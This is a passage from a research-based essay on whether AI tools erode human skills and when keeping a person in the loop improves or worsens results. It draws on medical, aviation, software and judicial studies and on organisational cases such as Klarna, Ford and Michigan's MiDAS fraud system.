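Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Sánchez uses "signal" for claims that rest on a single study or on a before-and-after comparison. The Polish result is a signal in that sense, and the Polish researchers have since described their work as hypothesis-generating.

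### Software and office work

Randomised experiments avoid many of these problems, because chance decides who gets the tool. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran one for the AI company Anthropic with 52 software engineers. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI help.

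Engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could have been due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. Engineers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which probably helped them learn.

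This is evidence about never-skilling, because the participants were new to the skill being tested. It covers a very short period. Anthropic points out that the quiz came right after the task and may not predict long-term skill. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those of late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when agents do the coding, because just working out what to ask the assistant made some participants think.

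Among participants who had AI, quiz scores varied with how they used it. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65% and took just two and a half minutes longer. However, the participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to start with.

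Anyone who wants to measure unaided skill has to make sure that participants don't use AI. In early pilots for the trial, a quarter to a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments on fractions and reading. Some participants had an AI assistant for the first part of a roughly 15-minute session. They then lost it without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone. People could skip a question without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

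In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final fraction problems, compared with 74% for those who had not. Much of that gap may have come from a flaw in the design. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it. When the team repeated the experiment with an unaided test at the start, the AI group solved 71% and the other group 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The gap in the reading experiment was larger than in this repeat, with scores of 76% for the AI group and 89% for the other.

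Adults do not forget fractions in ten minutes, so people who had used AI may have done worse because they had practised less and were less warmed up, or because they had got used to quick answers and were less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so they can't say whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. They worry that it could build up over months of daily use, but it could also fade within the hour. In the repeat experiment, people who said they had used AI mainly for answers did worse than those who had asked it for hints, though again they had chosen how to use it.

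*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) studies an accounting firm that relied for years on software to automate part of its accountants' work. When the firm withdrew the software, the accountants discovered that they no longer properly understood tasks they were still responsible for. The paper describes a vicious circle in which people who rely on software pay less attention to what it does and check its results less, so their knowledge fades and they rely on it more. Workers and managers may not notice the loss for years if the software keeps running. The study covers only one firm, however, and nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived.

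Companies now hold enormous records of how people use AI. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that these records show which tasks people do and what they produce, but not whether they could do the same work alone. She concludes that existing measurements can't establish whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

### How skill loss affects a decision about removal

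Skill loss makes it harder to reverse a mistaken decision to remove people from a process, which strengthens the case for measuring what they contribute first. A hotel that regrets dismissing its doorman can probably hire another within weeks, because other hotels still employ doormen. An insurer that wants its claims assessors back after five years may find that they are out of practice. If its competitors automated at the same time, there may be few practised assessors to hire, and there may soon be none if nobody has trained new ones.

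Skill loss can also distort measurements of AI's benefit. Suppose that using AI caused the entire fall in unaided detection in the Polish study. A hospital that looked only at the second period would see that doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of patients without AI and 25.3% with it, and would credit AI with an improvement of 2.9 percentage points. But the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients without AI before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI in this way, because doctors in the unaided group were also using AI on other days.

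Tests that start only after automation can also understate a person's contribution. In an invented example, a clerk used to catch 60 of every 100 bad claims but catches only 30 after two years of watching software. If the clerk will only keep watching, 30 is the right figure for deciding whether to keep the role. If the insurer could give the clerk regular practice again, the role might be worth nearly twice as much, minus the cost of the practice.

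Reduced effort can create the opposite error, in which the insurer overestimates what a clerk normally contributes. A clerk who skims on ordinary days may read every line during a two-week evaluation because a manager is watching.

### When a lost skill does not matter

Most people who own a calculator are slow at long division, and hardly anyone suffers for it. If a machine does a task reliably, people can spend the hours they once used to practise it on something more useful. Three days a year of refresher training is wasted if nobody will need the skill.

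van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, make this argument for medicine. They call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on AI to spot polyps might pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent, working badly or misleading them.

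The reply is convincing if the tool will be available whenever someone needs the task done, or if the task can wait until it is. Most colonoscopies can wait a day for a repair, but a pilot whose flight computer fails in the air has to navigate at once.

The reply also requires that someone can catch the tool's mistakes without the lost skill. Shen and Tamkin expect engineers to have less need to remember the exact wording of commands, because AI can supply it. But engineers still need to find errors as long as people are responsible for checking the code that AI writes, and that ability suffered most in their trial. If another program could find those errors more reliably than any engineer, the reply would apply to that skill too. The reply therefore gets stronger as AI improves, and an answer from 2026 may not hold in 2028.

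Tools may also cover only part of a task. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that AI may help doctors less with serrated polyps than with ordinary adenomas, though both kinds of growth can lead to cancer. A doctor who has learned to look for the AI's boxes instead of polyps could overlook the polyps it fails to mark.

Finally, some skills matter mainly because people need them to learn others. Liu and colleagues concede that a machine can do fractions, but argue that a child who never masters them will struggle with algebra. Similarly, an insurer may no longer need anyone to assess simple claims by hand, but it may still need people who can judge complicated ones, and those people may have learned by assessing simple claims. An experienced assessor can stop doing simple claims without much harm, but a trainee who never does any may never become experienced.

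### Practising without the tool

The obvious remedy is to make people do the work by hand from time to time, as Bainbridge recommended. The best evidence comes from aviation, where Haslbeck and Hoermann found that pilots with more recent practice flew more accurately. They suggest letting long-haul crews fly short routes as well. The pilots were not randomly assigned to their routes, so the groups could have differed in other ways, but practice is the most natural explanation.

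Some skills need more practice than others. Casner and colleagues conclude that occasional practice may be enough for handling the controls, if pilots learned to do it well in the first place. Navigation and fault-finding need more frequent practice, which pilots might get on an ordinary computer instead of in a full simulator. Switching off the autopilot but still following the steering commands on the display probably isn't enough, because the computer still works out much of what the pilot should do.

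The content of the practice matters too. Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots don't learn how to deal with unfamiliar ones. Similarly, a clerk who assesses the same ten sample claims by hand every year would probably learn little about assessing unusual claims.

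Employers can also discourage manual practice even when they say they want it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand on normal flights because they fear triggering alerts in flight-data monitoring systems. According to Halldale's summary of the survey, simulator training alone is not enough. Pilots may rarely fly by hand if their airline allows it but questions them about every small deviation.

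In medicine, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. They do not test the idea, and the Polish study raises a doubt about it. The clinics in that study already switched the AI off on some days, so doctors saw nearly half of their patients without it. Either that much practice did not prevent AI from eroding their skills, or something else caused the fall. A trial that gave some doctors regular days without AI and others none could help to show which explanation is right.

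For beginners, changing how the tool helps may work better than taking it away. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which secondary-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked alone. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. This is consistent with the better results of engineers who asked about concepts and of people who asked for hints. Fan proposes testing the idea by varying whether AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation, then linking records of its use to later tests taken without AI.

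Practising without automation on real cases can harm other people. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of patients with AI and 31.9% before they had it, so a patient examined on a practice day might leave with a polyp that the AI would have detected. A hospital could avoid this by using simulators or recorded examinations, or by having the AI check the video after the doctor has searched unaided but before the patient leaves. An insurer can avoid harm more easily, because a clerk can assess a claim by hand and compare the result with the software's before anyone is paid.

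## When does a person in the loop make results worse?

Practice can preserve people's ability to overrule a machine, but overruling it improves results only in the right cases. Suppose an insurer's software decides 950 of every 1,000 claims correctly, and a clerk overturns 20 of its decisions. A clerk who can't tell good decisions from bad will overturn about 19 correct ones and one wrong one, so the number of correct decisions falls from 950 to 932. The clerk breaks even only if 10 of the 20 overturned decisions were wrong, ten times as many as expected by chance. If an upgrade makes the software right 99% of the time, the clerk must do fifty times better than chance to break even.

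More generally, let *h* be how often the person is right in the cases they override, and *m* how often the machine is right in those same cases. On average, each override changes accuracy by

*h* − *m*.

A person who is less accurate than the machine overall can still improve results by overriding it only where it is weak. Call workers in Allegheny County did this when they investigated families whose risk the tool had understated. But if the machine is more accurate and the person cannot tell when it is wrong, overrides make results worse on average, however experienced or conscientious the person is.

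This treats all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a claim does ten times as much harm as wrongly paying one, a clerk who overturns only refusals does more good than harm as long as more than one in eleven of the refusals they overturn was wrong.

A person can also fail by trusting the machine too much, but can make decisions worse than the machine's own only by overruling it.

### People and AI in experiments

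*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did separately and together, which gave 370 comparisons in total. The paper put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

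People with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Tasks with a fixed set of options to decide between | −0.27 |
| Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 (could be chance) |
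| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

The average of −0.23 compares the combination sometimes with the AI alone and sometimes with the people alone, so it doesn't estimate what people contribute. Deciding whether to remove people requires comparing the combination with the AI alone. Where the AI was better than the people, adding a person made results worse by 0.54. Where the people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46 and beat the AI by even more, so removing them would have been a serious mistake.

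One of the experiments used the same set-up for two tasks, and adding people made results worse on one and better on the other. The AI alone was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four percentage points below the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, 17 points above the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, but they did not test this directly.

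These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and there was some reason to expect better results with newer systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies. People with AI again did better than people without it (*g* = 0.53, from 420 papers). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out the experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall (*g* = −0.20).

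The update's results are less encouraging for people who outperform the AI. In 2024 the combination clearly did better than such people alone, but in the newer studies it did not beat them by a wide margin. AI agents searched for and read the papers for the update, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work. The update also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so much of the evidence concerns models that companies have since replaced.

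### Doctors with and without a language model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known single example, a trial from late 2023. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

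The 92% is a rough estimate from three runs through the six cases. The researchers had refined the model's instructions beforehand, while the doctors had to work out for themselves what to ask. The model scored an estimated 16 percentage points higher than doctors working without it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and doctors have gained more from AI in more recent trials. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 with 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 skin doctors a program that answered multiple-choice questions and cited its sources. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled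 trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 and the same cases as the 2023 trial, but changed how doctors worked with the AI.

| Trial | AI model | Measure | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | Median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 | Mean score | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | Correct diagnosis in the top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
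| Chanda and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | Correct answers | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The counts that Chanda and colleagues give imply that the program was right in 644 of 736 decisions, which is the basis for the last figure in the table. The questions came from public question banks, which the model may have seen in training. The AI scored highest in all four trials, although its lead in the trial by Everett and colleagues was not statistically significant.

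In the kidney trial, the shortfall came mostly from doctors rejecting good advice, so a hospital that guarded only against doctors trusting the AI too much would have missed most of the problem. Doctors corrected only 85 of the 178 answers that they had first got wrong and GPT-5 had got right. When they were right at first and GPT-5 was wrong, they changed to a wrong answer in only one of 69 cases.

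In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than doctors working alone or controlling an AI in five tasks, including diagnosis, choosing tests and prescribing. They called the prospect "unsettling". According to epocrates' summary, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), their evidence included a test in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Specialists in internal medicine scored 15.9% on a subset of those cases. The argument is stronger because the models it relies on are already out of date. But nearly all the data came from written or simulated cases, and two of the four authors have commercial interests in AI that delivers medical care without a doctor.

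### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

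The AI was fake, it was wrong far more often than a real one would be, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. So the experiment shows that trained readers can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic. Automation bias made the radiologists much less useful as a check on the AI, but it didn't make the results worse than the AI's alone. The AI alone would have been wrong on all 12 mammograms, and the most experienced readers still got nearly half of them right.

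A machine can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a smaller study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers in British breast screening looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%.

Giving reasons for the advice, a common remedy, can make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues asked the skin doctors whether the program's citations supported its answer. When the doctor had been right and the program was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported the program. These numbers are small, and citations also made doctors much more willing to accept correct advice. According to a summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), another randomised study, by Jabbour and colleagues, found that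 biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that adding visual explanations did not solve the problem.

Training doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors either. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong suggestions misled physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI, so the problem isn't limited to machines.

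People may also fail to notice that a machine has stopped working. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

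Neely takes this as evidence that a human in the loop is a poor safeguard, but the figures can be read in two ways. While the AI was 90% accurate, the physicians did about 9 points worse than it would have done alone. When it was always wrong, they did 58 points better. If all errors matter equally and the AI is always in one of those two states, keeping the physicians pays if it spends more than

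9 ÷ (9 + 58) ≈ 13%

of its time completely broken. Few hospitals would use a system that broke down so often. If some errors are fatal, a much lower rate of failure could justify the physicians, but a program that compared the AI's answers with later test results might detect the fault sooner. A doctor sees one patient at a time and is badly placed to notice that a system is failing across a whole hospital. Sánchez gives the example of a sepsis warning model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone tested it independently. It turned out to miss two-thirds of cases.

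### Managers and judges

People in experiments know that little depends on their answers. Managers and judges who overrule an algorithm at work have real responsibilities, and they often have information that the algorithm lacks.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, published in 2018, the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. After the companies began using the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. But among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who more often chose a yellow applicant over a green one ended up with employees who left sooner. If those managers had known something useful that the test missed, their hires should have stayed longer. The study compared managers' overall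 records, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake.

In a 2023 working paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang looked individually at judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. The judges' success is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. To address this, the researchers statistically compared judges who handled similar cases but released different numbers of people.

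In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer. There was some evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm didn't have and overreacted less to striking recent events.

An average would have hidden that minority. Suppose, in an invented example, that ten judges make 100 overrides each. Nine of them are each right 45 times and wrong 55 times, so each adds ten mistakes. The tenth is right 70 times and wrong 30 times, which removes 40. Together they add 50 mistakes, and a court administrator who saw only that total would ban overrides. A ban would prevent those 50 mistakes, but letting only the tenth judge override would prevent 40 more.

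Finding the tenth judge is harder than this suggests. A judge who overrides at random has about a 3% chance of being right in at least 60 of 100 overrides, so about three in 100 unskilled judges would look skilled by luck. The administrator would have to check whether the judges who looked skilled kept doing well on new cases, which might take decades in a job with only a few overrides a year.

The effects of AI help also vary. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI did better than 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy. Its advice did not improve their performance on average, partly because they gave it too little weight. Rajpurkar warned that the average conceals "winners and losers", because the tool helped some radiologists and made others perform worse.

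### Oversight in name only

A person can make results worse without changing any decisions, if their presence leads an organisation to use a machine it would otherwise have rejected. Ben Green raised this concern in 2022 in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a review of 41 policies. He found that the policies relied on people to catch an algorithm's errors, although the available research suggested that people are bad at this. Green therefore wanted government agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the human oversight they propose works.

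The person may also become a "liability sponge", blamed for an accident they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside during a crash. Her examples included Air France Flight 447, whose pilots received much of the blame after the automation suddenly handed them control.

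Whether people can catch the errors they are held responsible for depends on the conditions of the job. A clerk who must approve 400 claims in an eight-hour day, for example, has 72 seconds for each, and may see only the software's summary. The clerk's signature makes them responsible for every wrong payment, but they have neither the time nor the information to find one, so firing them after a scandal would not prevent another.

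Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the use of "human in the loop" as a reassuring label to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They trace the phrase to control systems such as remotely operated robots, in which a person receives information and sends instructions back to the machine. Systems that make decisions about people usually have no such loop, so readers learn little from the phrase about what the person sees or can change. They suggest asking what effect the person is supposed to have and what the evidence for it is. If nobody can point to any effect, the label is probably humanwashing.

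That is a useful test, but the 2024 meta-analysis doesn't support the conclusion Wilson and colleagues draw from it, that better models may produce poorer outcomes. When the AI was better than the people, people who used it did much better than people who didn't (*g* = 0.74), though worse than the AI alone. Green's scepticism also has limits, since the Allegheny workers caught some of their tool's errors. Neither critique shows that oversight is always ineffective, but both give good reasons not to assume that it works.

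### Would a better role change the result?

Defenders of human involvement can reply that many of these experiments gave people a badly designed job, and the trial by Everett and colleagues supports them. In that trial, the doctor and GPT-4 each analysed the case, and the system then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors gained 10 points if they saw the AI's analysis first and 7 if they gave their own first, compared with 2 on the same cases in the 2023 trial, where they had an ordinary chatbot.

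The better design helped doctors get more out of the AI, but they still scored no higher than GPT-4 alone, so the result doesn't show that adding doctors improved on the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI repeated all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them first, compared with 3% when it had not. This is a flaw in the design, because a doctor may take the agreement as independent confirmation when the AI is only repeating the doctor's opinion.

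Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer is a popular way to reduce automation bias, but it is not reliable. When the AI in the heart-sound study was always wrong, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first.

Splitting the work between people and AI may be more promising. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave them separate parts of a task. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the work was split, though the studies also differed in other ways. Rajpurkar proposes that AI should read the X-rays it is confident about and doctors should read the rest, getting advice from the AI only when they are unsure. This would put people where they are most likely to help, but it would also remove them from every case in which the AI is confident.

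Another reply is that people in laboratory tasks lack information they would normally have. Goh and colleagues say their results should not be used to justify diagnosis by AI without a physician. Doctors had already talked to the patients, decided what mattered and written it down, so GPT-4 "alone" depended on much human work. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of studies of language models in medicine, in which the models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons. The models won less often when the task was more realistic and the clinicians were more experienced.

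This is a strong objection to replacing doctors on the basis of written cases. It is less convincing for hiring and bail, where the managers and judges had all the context their jobs normally provide and most of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. Meeting a defendant in person can give a judge relevant information, but it can also leave a vivid impression unrelated to whether the defendant will appear in court.

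Finally, a human role can have purposes other than accuracy. A manager might choose an applicant who will leave sooner but be a better colleague until then. A judge may think it unjust to jail someone for a small increase in risk. A study that measures only how long employees stay, or whether defendants break the conditions of release, could then record a good decision as a mistake.

An organisation that keeps a person in the loop for a purpose other than improving results has to name that purpose and check that the person serves it. It should also ask whether the purpose requires the power to override. For example, an insurer may want a clerk to explain refusals to customers and listen to their objections. If the clerk's overrides usually make decisions worse, the insurer could let the clerk send a disputed claim back for a second assessment but not change the result alone.

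## What happened when organisations removed people without measuring what they did?

Employers could run an experiment comparing a process with and without a person, but most remove the person and find out afterwards whether it mattered. Some have had to change course publicly. Their cases show what they checked beforehand, who noticed the trouble and how much of the old arrangement they restored. The cases don't show how often removal goes wrong, since they became well known because it did.

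### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, moved much of its customer service to an AI chatbot in early 2024. According to Gizmodo, Klarna claimed that within a month the chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer service conversations, and later that it was doing the work of 700 agents. The company's own headcount fell from 3,800 to 2,000. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, attributed the fall to "natural attrition", not layoffs.

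Klarna did measure some of its chatbot's performance. In February 2024 it announced that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11. But in May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025).

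Klarna hasn't published figures for the drop in quality, so it is hard to say what the earlier measurements missed. One possibility is that the averages hid a few difficult cases. If a chatbot quickly settles 95 routine questions and badly mishandles five disputed payments, the average satisfaction score will hardly move. A spokesperson later said Klarna needed human agents "for complex, sensitive cases", which fits this explanation. Joshua Hong's Fortune article *‘AI rebounding’* (2026) quotes that remark and adds that the company had begun to hire a "small number" of highly skilled people directly.

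Klarna's reversal was much smaller than the headlines suggested. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which remote workers logged in when they wanted to work. Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna used through outside contractors, so the trial was partly a change of contractor. The company still wasn't replacing employees who left, and its spokesperson told Fortune "we're very much still AI-first". According to ITPro, Siemiatkowski also said the change did not necessarily mean mass rehiring. By November 2025, Klarna was claiming that its chatbot did the work of 853 agents, more than before the reversal. The case is good evidence that some customers need to be able to reach a person, but it does little to show that Klarna was wrong to automate most of the conversations.

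### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank told its main union that it would cut 90 roles. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its line for incoming enquiries. The bank had looked at call volumes first. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

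The staff disagreed. The Finance Sector Union says in *WIN* that its members saw calls increasing while managers offered overtime and told team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the cuts.

Both accounts of the calls could be true. Suppose staff used to answer 50,000 calls a week, demand rises to 55,000, and the bot takes 2,000 of them (invented figures, apart from the 2,000). The bot works as the bank claimed, but staff now have 53,000 calls to answer, 3,000 more than before. To decide how many people it needed, the bank had to forecast demand as well as measure the bot's effect. The union says management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months. The bank told Information Age only that the assessment "did not adequately consider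 all relevant business considerations".

Neither explanation mentions wrong answers or angry customers, though many retellings say the bot failed at the job. The case is also a poor example of the doorman fallacy, because the staff's contribution, answering the phone, was in their job description. The bank misjudged how much of that work remained.

The bank apologised and let the 45 employees choose whether to keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take redundancy. It could correct the mistake within weeks because the employees could see the queue of calls and their union could challenge the bank's figures.

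### Ford

In June 2026 many outlets reported that Ford had brought back hundreds of engineers whom it had tried to replace with AI. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) is typical. But in a press release about its improved quality, Ford (2026) said it had "hired roughly 300 veteran engineers", and did not mention rehiring or any failure of AI. In a statement quoted in Rogelberg's *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (2026), a spokesperson gave the figure as "more than 350 experienced tech specialists".

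Some of the 350 engineers were new to Ford. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers* says that many were former employees and others came from suppliers. Bussewitz (2026) wrote for the Associated Press that Ford had "hired or promoted" the engineers, and GoAuto wrote that it had brought back, hired or promoted them. Any who were promoted already worked at Ford. The hiring took place over three years, although Joshua Hong's article dates it to June 2026.

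According to Quartz (2026), experienced engineers left Ford before the company had captured what they knew, and Ford then relied too heavily on AI for quality control. These reports do not describe Ford dismissing engineers to make room for software. Charles Poon, Ford's vice-president for vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and giving it design information would be enough. He also told reporters that Ford had paid too little attention to the experience of engineers who had worked on several generations of vehicles.

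That experience seems to have been largely knowledge of how designs fail. The veterans now run compulsory weekly reviews to find weaknesses before a design reaches the factory. They also train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools. Ford still uses AI inspection, and one of its camera systems checks hose and electrical connections at 33 plants.

It is much harder to say how much the veterans improved Ford's cars. The company rose from 15th in JD Power's survey of new-car quality in 2023 to first among mainstream brands in 2026. But over roughly the same period it replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing, brought suppliers into the design process earlier and overhauled its software testing. Infotainment, the screens and software that drivers use, improved most, and veteran hardware engineers probably had little to do with that. Recalls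 don't settle the question either, because many concern cars designed years earlier. By July 2025, when the hiring was well under way, Ford had issued 90 recalls that year, already more than any carmaker had ever issued in a full year.

Ford's executives know the company well and had little to gain from admitting a mistake, so their view that they undervalued experience deserves some weight. But they made that judgement afterwards, and Ford hasn't said that it measured its veteran engineers' contributions before they left.

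### Michigan's fraud system

Staff at Michigan's unemployment agency used to decide whether a mismatch between a claimant's account and an employer's records was fraud, an honest mistake or an error by the employer. In October 2013 the agency began leaving many of these decisions to a computer system called MiDAS. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised claimants' allegations that the system sent people a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and treated failure to reply within ten days as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits.

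By mid-2015 the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later checked some of these cases and found the 93% error rate that Crootof and colleagues cite. The people accused discovered the problem first, followed by their lawyers and local journalists. The television station FOX 17 (2016) had been reporting on wrongful accusations for a year when the state's auditor criticised the agency for not telling people why it had accused them.

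The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and gave them back to trained staff. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the unemployment agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The agency's director, Dale (2023), said in a letter to the state auditor that a $78 million system would replace the old one.

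Staff may have caught some errors, but they also approved thousands of false accusations, so removing them does not explain all the errors. Partway through a review of cases in which staff had been involved, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) had overturned 6,872 of 14,454 fraud decisions, or 47.5%.

One faulty rule explains most of those. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but the agency paid benefits by the week, so it averaged each quarter's wages over 13 weeks. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job and truthfully reports no earnings for the other seven. The average is $500 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden $500 in every week without work.

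Averaging accounted for 72% of the decisions that the agency overturned in the group with staff involvement, or about 4,950 cases. If nothing else was wrong with those cases, a correct rule would have reduced the share overturned from 47.5% to about 13%. Adding reviewers who applied the same rule would have reduced it much less, since they would have confirmed the error if they only checked the computer's arithmetic. Reviewers could have caught the error if they were free to telephone employers and ask for weekly wages.

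### Robodebt

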